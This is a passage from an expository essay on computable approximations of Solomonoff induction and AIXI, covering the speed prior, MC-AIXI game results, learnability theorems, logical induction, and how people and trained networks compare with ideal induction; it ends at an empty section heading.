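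If so, engineers could copy the information into a computer, since a genome is finite, but they might not be able to derive it from scratch. That would support the "unaffordable" version of the weakened premise 2. But there is no evidence for it, and the time needed to find *n* digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of *n*. If evolution is a computable process, it's hard to see how it could have found more than a handful of digits in a few billion years.

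### The speed prior

Limits like *l* and *t* are abrupt. If *t* is a million steps, a program that takes one step more gets no weight at all. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* proposed a gradual penalty instead. It required the data that Levin's method can't compute within time *t* to have a total prior probability of 1/*t*. The resulting speed prior makes data less probable the longer they take to compute.

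Filan and colleagues later introduced a close relative that is easier to write down. The prior probability of a string *x* is

S(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|) / *t*(*p*, *x*)

where the sum covers the programs *p* that print *x*, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that *p* takes to do so. It is Solomonoff's formula with each weight divided by the running time.

Suppose that a 10-bit program prints the data in a billion steps and a 20-bit program does so in a thousand. Solomonoff's rule gives the shorter program about 1,000 times as much weight as the faster one. Filan and colleagues' formula gives the faster program about 1,000 times as much weight as the shorter one. Schmidhuber's version in effect counts the length twice, which makes the two weights roughly equal.

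The division by time makes the prior computable. Under Solomonoff's rule, a short program might print the data after a trillion years and still contribute its full weight, so there is no point at which a computer can safely stop running programs. Under the speed prior, the programs that take more than a million steps together contribute at most one millionth, so a computer that needs the answer to within one millionth can ignore them.

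Filan and colleagues proved that both versions learn well if the data can be computed quickly. When a program can generate a deterministic sequence in *polynomial time*, the number of wrong predictions in the first *n* bits grows at most like the logarithm of *n*. Polynomial time means that the number of steps needed to generate those bits grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Their own version also does well on random data if a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. Whether Schmidhuber's version does too was still an open question.

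But neither version can itself run in polynomial time. If a predictor based on either one ran in polynomial time, Putnam's adversary could construct its sequence in polynomial time too. The predictor would have to learn that sequence with few mistakes, yet it would get every bit wrong.

Here the diagonal argument implies a long running time instead of uncomputability. Filan and colleagues give upper bounds on that time that are exponential for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for their own, though both are lower when the sequence is itself easy to compute. A defender of the weakened premise 2 could cite this as a case in which a learner close to the ideal takes too long to run, but the long running time comes from requiring the learner to cover every polynomial, however high the power. If the class contains only the sequences whose first *n* bits take at most *n*² steps, for example,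 a polynomial-time learner can go through a list of programs, add one more to its mixture with each new bit, and learn every pattern in the class. Because this is still a blind search, reaching a 1,000-bit program on the list could take absurdly long.

### A version of AIXI that plays games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011), which Hutter co-authored, introduced the first practical agent based on AIXI. The agent replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts. It predicts with context-tree weighting instead of Solomonoff's rule, and it plans by sampling possible futures instead of working through all of them.

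Context-tree weighting improves on the tallies that Putnam's adversary defeated earlier. One of its hypotheses is that the past doesn't matter, so a single tally of 0s and 1s is enough. Another is that the next bit depends on the last one, which requires two tallies. In others, the next bit depends on the last two or more bits, perhaps only in some cases. Each hypothesis is a tree that branches on the values of earlier bits, with a separate tally at each endpoint.

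The method averages the predictions of all trees up to some depth *D*, giving simpler trees more weight. If *D* is 1, there are only two trees, and each starts with half the weight. After the ten bits 0101010101, the tree with two tallies has about 99% of the weight, and the method predicts that the next bit will be 0 with a probability of about 90%.

The number of trees grows roughly like 2^(2^*D*) with the maximum depth *D*, so nobody could average them one at a time at a depth of 96. But the trees share most of their branches. At each branching point, the method averages two probabilities, one for a tree that stops there and one for all the trees that continue. It works from the endpoints back to the root to get the exact average over all trees, and the work for each new bit is only proportional to *D*.

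To plan, the agent simulates a future by choosing actions and drawing the environment's responses from its learned model. It records the total reward and repeats this many times. It samples actions more often if they have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it relies on random samples. In tic-tac-toe, the agent used 2,500 simulated futures, while a full search nine cycles ahead would have to consider at least 10^47.

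Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games and mazes without telling it the rules. It received observations and rewards as strings of bits and had to work out what its actions did. The table gives its average reward per cycle in eight of the nine, along with the result when a simpler planner, which doesn't build a search tree, used the same learned model.

| Game | Reward | Reward with simpler planner | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
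|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

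All of these scores are at or near the best possible. In the tiger game, the agent loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the door hiding gold. Each time it listens, it loses 1 point and gets a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single report would lose 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two matching reports would gain about 6.7, so it is better to keep listening after the first report. In the extended version, the agent must also listen while sitting and stand up before opening a door. This takes more planning, and the simpler planner lost points.

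In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, and then to play paper. Scissors breaks even against a random opponent, and the certain win with paper comes in one round out of four on average, so the strategy earns 0.25 points per round. The agent's score matches this, which suggests that it had learned to invite a loss to rock so that it could win the next round.

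*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of an earlier version, reports that Active-LZ, a rival learning program, still fell short of the best strategy in this game after 100 million rounds. The paper also notes that the hardest part of tic-tac-toe was learning not to make illegal moves, each of which lost the game at once.

Kuhn poker uses three cards, but players can still bluff. The opponent played a strategy that nobody can beat by more than an average of 1/18 of a chip per round, and the agent reached that limit.

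The ninth test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only the walls beside it and whatever was in a direct line of sight, and could smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors, possibly because it could remember fewer than four moves. Its context covered 96 bits, and each cycle of the game took up 26.

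### What the games show about premise 2

Good play in these small games did not require the uncomputable part of AIXI. Even AIXI could not average more than 1/18 of a chip per round against the Kuhn poker opponent. A program on an ordinary workstation reached the same average, though AIXI might have reached it sooner.

A convergence theorem also explains why this kind of learner can succeed. Veness and colleagues prove it for weighted mixtures over any countable class of hypotheses, using essentially the same argument that works for Solomonoff's rule. If the class contains the true environment, the total expected squared error is at most minus the natural logarithm of that environment's initial weight. The guarantee therefore requires the class to include the truth, or something close to it, but not every computable pattern. A learner that covered the patterns people actually meet would have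 the same kind of guarantee as ideal induction in the situations that matter to them.

But nobody has shown that such a class is both rich enough for human life and practical to search. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. They also chose the memory length and planning horizon separately for each game. An ideal trade-off between exploring and earning reward required too much computation, so they made the agent act mostly at random at first. They didn't test people on the same unlabelled streams of bits, so the results don't show how far the agent was from human ability even in these games.

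A defender of the weakened premise 2 can therefore accept every result in the table and reply that the games were easy because they were small. That is a fair response to anyone who thinks the experiments settle the question, but it isn't evidence that the required computation becomes infeasible before a learner reaches the human level. The enormous amount of computation AIXItl needs isn't evidence of this either, since context-tree weighting avoids a similar growth in computation by exploiting what its hypotheses have in common.

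Putnam's example of the prime numbers shows this agent's weakness and suggests how to improve it. A tree of depth 96 can express only laws based on the last 96 bits, the kind Carnap accepted. Suppose a sequence has a 1 at each prime position and a 0 everywhere else. Consecutive primes can be arbitrarily far apart, so the last 96 bits are sometimes all 0s, and the agent can't determine whether the next position is prime by counting what followed those bits before. It would therefore never fully learn the pattern, although people can discover it.

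Veness and colleagues suggest branching on other yes-or-no questions about the history, not just on what an earlier bit was. If one of the questions is whether the next position is prime, a single branch captures the whole pattern, and the method remains computable. But in their proposal, the programmer still has to choose the questions.

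## 2006–2025: What computable approximations can and cannot guarantee

The agent that learned Kuhn poker approximates AIXI only loosely because it can't fully learn a pattern like the primes unless a programmer gives it the right question. People who reject premise 2 often say that computers don't need ideal induction because they can "just approximate it". Approximating it could mean learning nearly every pattern that ideal induction learns, making nearly the same predictions, or producing guesses that approach the ideal ones over time. Since 2006, theorists have worked out how much of this a computer can do.

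### Legg's theorem

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no short program can learn even all the simple ones. A predictor that learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually to count as having learned a sequence.

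The proof uses Putnam's adversary and keeps track of its length:

1. Take any computable predictor. The adversary's program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines that flip each prediction. Say that these lines take 100 bits.
2. The adversary's sequence is therefore at most 100 bits more complex than the predictor.
3. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
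4. Now suppose that the predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. Then the adversary's sequence must be more complex than that.
5. So the predictor has a complexity of more than 999,900 bits.

A predictor barely longer than this minimum exists. It contains *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. After seeing *k* bits, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit printed by one that fits the data. For large enough *k*, only the programs that print forever print that many. For *n* = 1,000, *h* takes up only about 1,000 bits, but no program can calculate it for every *n*.

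Legg also proved that mathematicians can't certify such predictors beyond a certain complexity. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some very large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to *n* bits. A short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor with such a proof. That predictor would have a short description, which contradicts the theorem. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

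A defender of the weakened premise 2 could cite both results, since they imply that very general learners are complicated and that nobody will find them by proof. But complexity alone is not a great obstacle. The human genome's three billion or so letters take up about six billion bits, and engineers routinely train larger neural networks. Engineers can also find out that a learner is useful without proving that it is universal.

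Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complicated predictor, and there is no sign that people learn any of those. Legg shows that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can print within 2^*n* steps. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and uses the first one that fits those bits to predict the next. The same method works with a limit of 2^(2^*n*) steps. However, the short predictor is far too slow to use, since after 50 bits it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps for its next prediction.

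### Agents that cannot be optimal everywhere

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked the same kind of question about agents that act. They call an agent weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its behaviour and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but they must become ever rarer.

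No computable agent achieves this in every computable environment. For any such agent, a computable environment can offer two buttons, simulate the agent in each cycle to predict which one it will press, and award one point only for pressing the other. The agent never earns a point, while an agent that knew the environment would earn one every cycle.

This proof covers only agents that don't use random numbers. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether randomness could help, though they thought it unlikely. Legg's treatment of random predictors suggests how to adapt the environment. The environment can calculate the probability that the agent will press each button and reward the less likely choice, which limits the agent to about half of the available points.

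Lattimore and Hutter admit that their theorem looks like a problem for artificial general intelligence, but don't think it is a serious one. The hostile environment is about as complex as the agent and is designed only to defeat it, and the world doesn't generally seem to be like that. Other learners might be like that, and then each might have to become ever more complex to keep up. A program that uses random numbers can also meet the weak standard in large restricted classes, such as all environments that have finitely many states, move between them by fixed rules and give rewards that are fractions.

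The theorem would support premise 2 only if human-level intelligence required this kind of optimality. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, although uncomputable, also fails to meet even the weak standard, because it eventually stops exploring in some environments.

A stronger standard requires the agent to become optimal outright, not just on average. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent of any kind can meet it, provided a program can calculate how the agent weighs future rewards against present ones. Suppose one button, "up", gives half a point and the other, "down", gives nothing. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. But in another environment that has looked the same so far, pressing "down" for long enough unlocks a full point per press forever. The agent stops too soon to discover this, so it fails the standard there. People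 are in the same position when they give up something unpleasant that might later have become rewarding.

These standards are also too lenient in one respect. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal if no other behaviour could do better from inside the trap. A standard is a poor test of intelligence if AIXI fails it and a hopelessly trapped agent can pass it.

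### Degrees of uncomputability

Leike proves that a limit computable agent, though uncomputable, can meet the weak standard in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as its horizon doesn't grow too quickly. So it matters how uncomputable something is, which Leike and Hutter measured for Solomonoff's rule and AIXI in 2015 using a scale called the *arithmetical hierarchy*.

The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". The answer to "Does this program ever stop?" is yes if *there is* a step at which the program stops. Running the program can confirm a yes but not a no. The answer to "Does this program stop on every input?" is yes if *for every* input *there is* such a step. Running the program can't confirm a yes, because there are infinitely many inputs, or a no, because a program that is still running might stop later.

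A quantity is at level Δ₁ if it is computable. It is at level Δ₂ if a computer could calculate it with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly. Δ₂ is the same as limit computable, the highest level that an ordinary program can approach by successive guesses. Δ₃ and Δ₄ need more powerful oracles, which answer halting questions about computers that have oracles.

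Solomonoff's predictions are in Δ₂. AIXI's level depends on the version, and the table gives the upper bound that *On the Computability of AIXI* proves for each.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The exact versions are a level harder to compute because of ties. Suppose a red button and a blue button are worth exactly the same, and the agent should press red in a tie. A program's estimates for red and blue might be 0.501 and 0.500, then 0.5001 and 0.5002, then 0.50002 and 0.50001, and so on. The program would switch between the buttons forever, because no finite number of estimates can show that two values are equal. Leike and Hutter prove that ties cause this problem for optimal agents in some specially built environments.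 For AIXI itself, they show only that Δ₃ is enough when its lifetime is finite.

An agent that accepts a loss of up to 0.01 doesn't have this problem. It can keep its current choice until another looks better by more than 0.01. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

The infinite horizon causes a different problem, because Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing output, and nobody can identify all of them by running them for a finite time. For some universal machines, even a near-optimal AIXI of this type isn't limit computable.

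Leike and Hutter therefore revised the definition to count every reward the agent receives. Their main reason was that this change makes a near-optimal AIXI limit computable for every universal machine. The revision also removes an odd preference. In one environment they describe, an agent that follows the original definition prefers an action that earns a tiny fraction of a point and then nothing forever to one that earns a full point, after which the environment ends.

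### A limit without a known error

Computer scientists call a program that approaches a limit-computable quantity an anytime algorithm, because its user can stop it at any moment and take the current guess. If the quantity is uncomputable, no program can calculate how long the algorithm has to run to get close. If one could, another program could run the algorithm for that long and stop, and the quantity would be computable.

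The toy example with three programs shows how a learner's estimate can change sharply without warning. After the learner has seen two zeros, the remaining programs have weights of 32/256 and 1/256, and both predict another zero. After ten zeros, the first program predicts a zero and the second predicts a one, so the learner's estimate for another zero is 32/33, or 97%. Now suppose that a 2-bit program has been running since the beginning without printing anything, and after a year it prints ten zeros and a one. Its weight is 64/256, so the estimate for another zero falls to 32/97, or 33%.

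So the existence of a limit doesn't justify much confidence in any particular prediction. Anyone who wants to show that computers can reach the human level must give another reason to trust an approximation.

There are other reasons to trust a predictor, though. People judge weather forecasters by how often it rains after a forecast of rain, without knowing how close the forecast was to Solomonoff's. Valiant's bound guarantees a low error rate after a known number of examples, as long as its assumptions hold. People also consult doctors, although nobody knows how far a human expert is from ideal induction.

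### Neth's dilemma

Ideal induction comes in infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine. Its defenders reply that all the versions agree in the long run. When critics complain that none of them is computable, the usual reply is that computers can approximate them. Neth argues that these two replies don't fit together:

1. An approximation is useful only if people can calculate its probabilities, so it has to be computable.
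2. By Putnam's argument, every computable method gives some computable sequence a probability of zero.
3. Two approximations can have different blind spots, so one may learn a sequence that the other never learns.
4. On such a sequence, they may disagree forever.

Two versions of the game-playing agent would disagree in this way about the sequence that marks the primes with 1s. One predicts from the last 96 bits, and the other can also test whether the next position is prime. The first prime that follows at least 96 consecutive non-primes is 370,373. There, and at infinitely many later primes, the first version gives the 1 a low probability, while the second gives it a probability close to 1.

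More evidence can even increase disagreement. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one learner gives zero probability to something that another considers possible, the second must give some probability to shared evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

A defender of Solomonoff's rule can therefore either keep long-run agreement and accept that the rule is uncomputable, or use computable approximations and give up guaranteed agreement. Neth points out that allowing only approximations that agree about what is impossible would rule out some computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's rule was attractive because it rules out none of them.

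An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that a person might hold the uncomputable probabilities and use approximations only to work them out. He doubts that a physical agent can hold such probabilities, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. Defenders of premise 2 would disagree, since they think people do something of this kind.

### Does human-level intelligence need universal convergence?

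Neth's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants Solomonoff's rule to be an objective foundation for science. It has less force against human-level AI, because universal convergence is a guarantee about every computable source, given unlimited data. A person learns from one lifetime of experience, and most of what people learn doesn't involve sequences an adversary built to defeat them.

People also don't seem to converge in the way the guarantee requires. They often disagree after seeing the same evidence, and the statistician Leonard Savage, whom Neth quotes, thought that some of this disagreement is not due to dishonesty or errors in reasoning. Perhaps people would all agree if they lived forever, but nobody has evidence of this, and someone could have human-level intelligence even if they would never come to agree with everyone else.

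A defender of premise 2 might instead cite science, where researchers often come to agree over generations. Their agreement shows that they can converge on the patterns they have found, but not that they would converge on every computable pattern. Scientists with similar brains and training could share a blind spot and never notice it.

But the dilemma does matter for AI, because a plan to approximate ideal induction is incomplete until the builder chooses which approximation to use. Ideal learners with different inductive biases eventually agree about any computable source, whereas a computable learner may never overcome a poor choice of bias.

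### Logical induction

Another response is to hold computable methods to a standard they can meet instead of asking them to imitate an uncomputable one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does this for uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, while real reasoners have to calculate the digit first.

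Their method assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% therefore means that traders can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The method meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

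Suppose the method always prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share for each of many digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would pay out an average of 10 cents per share and keep 40. To prevent unlimited profits, the method must let its price approach 10 cents, unless some efficient strategy can predict the digits better.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm that meets the criterion, even with statements built like Putnam's adversary. For example, a statement can be true exactly when today's price for it is below 50 cents, so a price of 40 cents would make it true. The algorithm's prices for such statements approach 50 cents, and no permitted strategy can make unlimited profits from them.

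The algorithm can also assign probabilities to sequences of bits. Given unlimited time, it would settle on probabilities that predict at least as well as Solomonoff's, apart from a fixed penalty. This doesn't contradict premise 1, because the probabilities it would settle on are uncomputable, even though those it assigns on any particular day are computable.

So a computable method can have its own non-arbitrary standard of good reasoning, which weakens the idea that anything short of ideal induction is a makeshift. Polynomial time isn't essential to the criterion, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work.

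The result doesn't help anyone who wants to build a human-level learner soon. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has poor bounds on how quickly its guarantees take effect.

### Which classes can a computable learner learn?

In Valiant's probably approximately correct learning, theorists can say quite precisely when uncomputability gets in the way. In the usual theory, they measure a class of hypotheses by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses in the class can label "yes" or "no" in every possible way. For example, suppose each hypothesis labels whole numbers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. These hypotheses can label the numbers 10 and 20 in all four ways, but they can't label any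 three numbers in every way, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. So the class has a VC dimension of 2.

A central theorem of the field says that a learner for a class exists exactly when its VC dimension is finite. But the "learner" in this theorem can be any mathematical function, including an uncomputable one. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues asked what happens if the learner has to be a program. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, describes one of their examples:

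1. Number all programs. Hypothesis *i* says "yes" to the number 2*i*. It also says "yes" to 2*i* + 1 if program *i* stops when it receives its own number as input. It says "no" to everything else.
2. Suppose that the learner sees only the example "14: yes", again and again. Only hypothesis 7 fits.
3. If the learner has to choose a hypothesis from the class, it must choose this one, and that commits it to an answer about the number 15.
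4. The answer about 15 reveals whether program 7 stops. A learner that could always do this would solve the halting problem.

This class has a finite VC dimension, but no program can learn it using only hypotheses from the class. Allowing hypotheses outside the class solves this. The learner can say "yes" to 14 and "no" to everything else, and add 15 only if an example requires it. It will then make few mistakes on further examples from the same source, without ever finding out whether program 7 stops.

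This is a small model of the dispute over premise 2. The perfect answer may be uncomputable while an equally useful answer is easy to compute. But such a substitute doesn't always exist. Sterkenburg proves that there is a hypothesis class with finite VC dimension that no program can learn, even when it can use hypotheses outside the class. He also proves that no program can determine whether a computable learner can learn any given class.

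*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) identifies exactly which classes of hypotheses a program can learn when it can use hypotheses from outside the class. A class is learnable in this sense if, and only if, for some number *k*, a program can take any *k* + 1 inputs and find a labelling that no hypothesis in the class produces. For intervals, *k* is 2, and the program labels the three inputs, in increasing order, "yes, no, yes". Any finite class of computable hypotheses also meets this condition, since a program can check each one.

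*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends the result to problems with more than two possible labels. Learners that must also withstand tampering with their inputs seem harder to characterise. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) proposes a similar measure for them and proves that it must be finite for a computable learner to exist, but that finiteness does not guarantee one.

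Defenders of the "uncomputable" version of the weakened premise 2 can use this theory to state their claim precisely, but they would have to show that people learn a class that fails the test. The known examples of such classes encode answers to the halting problem, and nobody has found one among the things people learn. These results don't address how long learning takes, so the "unaffordable" version needs separate arguments.

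### Agents outside their own hypothesis class

AIXI and its approximations share another limitation. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world that contains another AIXI is generally not among its hypotheses. The theorems about how well AIXI learns apply only when the true environment is one of those hypotheses, so they don't cover such a world.

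AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It needs far more time per cycle than it allows its candidate programs, so it isn't one of them. Learners that run all their hypotheses usually have this difficulty, because running all of them takes longer than running any one. The difficulty matters because real agents meet others about as complex as themselves all the time. Game theorists call it the grain of truth problem, because each player's beliefs need to give at least a grain of probability to what the other players will really do.

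One repair gives every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about whether a program that uses random numbers will print 1 with a probability above some threshold. The program can itself consult the same oracle. For example, it could query whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, and then print 1 only if the answer is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

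Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used such an oracle in 2016 to construct a class of environments that contains ideal agents for that same class. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this approach to a very wide range of games. Their class of strategies contains all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues proposed a related repair the same year. Their agents predict their own actions together with their future observations, so each treats itself as part of the world. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

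These repairs make the ideal more coherent but not computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approach their answers without being able to calculate how close it is.

People face the same problem with one another, because nobody can fully simulate another person's brain in their own. They manage with rough models, such as the guess that a colleague who skipped lunch will be irritable that afternoon.

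## 2019–2026: How people and trained networks compare with ideal induction

Premise 2 implies that people carry out ideal induction, and psychologists can check whether people behave that way. An ideal learner may be slow at first, but it eventually learns every computable pattern. So if people keep getting a simple pattern wrong however often they see it, that is evidence against the premise.

### How people remember tones

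In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people sequences made from two tones, A and B. The first experiment used ten sequences of 16 tones each, too many tones to remember one by one. Participants heard the same sequence repeatedly and had to respond whenever one of its tones changed.

The theory behind the experiment is that people store such a sequence as a short description in a mental language. The language has instructions for staying on the same tone, switching to the other one, and repeating whatever is inside brackets. A sequence's complexity is the length of its shortest description. AAABBBAAABBB is no more complex than AAABBB, for example, because one repetition can be placed inside another.

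This measure predicted people's behaviour very well. It had a correlation of 0.94 with their ratings of complexity and 0.98 with a combined score for how quickly and accurately they noticed changed tones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This preference for short descriptions is computable, unlike Solomonoff's rule, which it resembles. The language can describe any sequence of two tones but cannot express every program, so a computer can always find the shortest description.

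The preference also has limits. With 12 tones, the second correlation fell to 0.63. With six tones, complexity had no detectable effect once Planton and colleagues allowed for how often each tone followed the other, perhaps because people can memorise six tones. Participants also found ABBAABABBAAB harder than the theory predicted, although it is only ABBAAB played twice.

On the most complex 16-tone sequences, participants noticed only 41% of the changes, while a program that stored 16 bits would have caught them all. Participants noticed 96% of the changes when the new tone never normally occurred, so inattention doesn't explain the misses.

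Human-level general intelligence means doing about as well as people do with the memories they actually have. A defender of premise 2 could say that people have an ideal rule for learning and that poor memory stops them from using it fully. Even if so, people's performance falls short of ideal induction, so a machine doesn't need ideal induction to match it.

### How people learn rules

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, gave 389 people a harder problem, which was to learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. There were 100 rules. Eleven times for each rule, participants saw an input list, typed their guess at the output, and then saw the correct answer.

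One rule turns [9, 2] into [9, 9, 2, 2]. Nearly everyone learned within three examples that it repeats each number. Another gives these results:

- [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]
- [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]

The output consists of the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half the participants never worked this out.

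Participants gave the right answer 52% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would be right about once in 10^30 attempts. Average accuracy ranged from 87% on the easiest rule to 4% on the hardest. The hardest rule, which a short program can carry out, uses the first two numbers to determine which part of the remaining list to copy. Within eight examples, at least one person had learned each of 99 rules, but only two of those rules were learned by everyone.

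These failures are weaker evidence against premise 2 than the missed tones are. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the total error but not how soon the learner gets things right, so an ideal learner might also fail on some of these rules after eleven examples, depending on which universal machine it uses.

The more important result is that an ordinary program did about as well as people. Rule and colleagues' program, MPL, searches for rules, but its language includes ways of revising a rule as well as ways of building one. One of these compares several examples and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. MPL matched people's typical performance when it could take 500,000 search steps per example, and it stayed within the human range with only 20. (The median participant took 14.7 seconds to answer.)

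MPL never gave a correct answer for 12 of the rules, all of which involve applying a step repeatedly. People do well on some of these, such as reversing a list or adding up its numbers.

MPL's efficiency is also relevant to the claim that human-like learning requires too much computation. Fleet, a rival program, searches the same space of rules without MPL's revising operations. On average, MPL had found better hypotheses after 5,000 steps than Fleet had after five million. Because both programs can express the same rules, the thousandfold difference in steps comes from MPL's inductive bias.

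### What training a network to predict does

Engineers now usually train a neural network on a huge number of sequences instead of building such biases in by hand. The network reads each sequence one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average penalty, which is the logarithmic one from Solomonoff's theory.

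In the toy example with three programs, suppose that of every 41 training sequences, 32 come from the program that prints 0 forever, 8 from the one that alternates, and 1 from the one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. All 41 start with a 0, and 33 of them continue with another. The network's average penalty is lowest if it gives that second 0 a probability of 33/41, which is the probability the ideal learner gives. The same 33 sequences all start with ten 0s, and 32 of them continue with a 0, so the best probability for another 0 at that point is 32/33, again the same as the ideal learner's.

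The network only has to match the frequencies in its training data. It doesn't have to list any programs or calculate their weights. After training, it can adapt to a new sequence while its own weights stay fixed, because its predictions depend on everything it has read so far in that sequence.

To approximate Solomonoff's rule, researchers can train a network on the output of programs generated by coin tosses, so that each program appears as often as its weight in the rule requires. Because of the halting problem, these programs need limits on their length and running time. As the limits rise, the frequencies of the outputs approach Solomonoff's prior.

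### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and collected up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs print nothing interesting, but choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They also proved that this kind of change still leaves a universal prior, though for a different universal machine.

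The researchers compared five types of network, each in three sizes. These included the transformer, the type behind today's large language models, and the LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. The random programs supplied one of three kinds of training data.

One kind of data came from random trees like those in context-tree weighting, the prediction method in the game-playing version of AIXI. The best possible predictor for these data is known and computable, so researchers can measure how far a network falls short of it. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came very close.

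The other kind came from 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

On the random programs, larger networks did better, and every network did worse at predicting the output of longer programs. Because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions, Grau-Moya and colleagues used the lengths of the programs, after removing useless instructions, to calculate a limit that the ideal learner's penalty can't exceed. All the networks had penalties below this limit, without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, so the networks might still be far from ideal.

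Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than chance on the 15 tasks, which suggests that they had learned something general. But transformers trained on the trees or on the 15 tasks did badly on the same kind of data when the test sequences had 1,024 symbols instead of 256. A learner that had identified the program behind a sequence would predict the later symbols by continuing to run it. The LSTMs did better on the longer tree sequences, so the weakness may come from the transformer's design rather than from this kind of training.

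### How close to the ideal is close enough?

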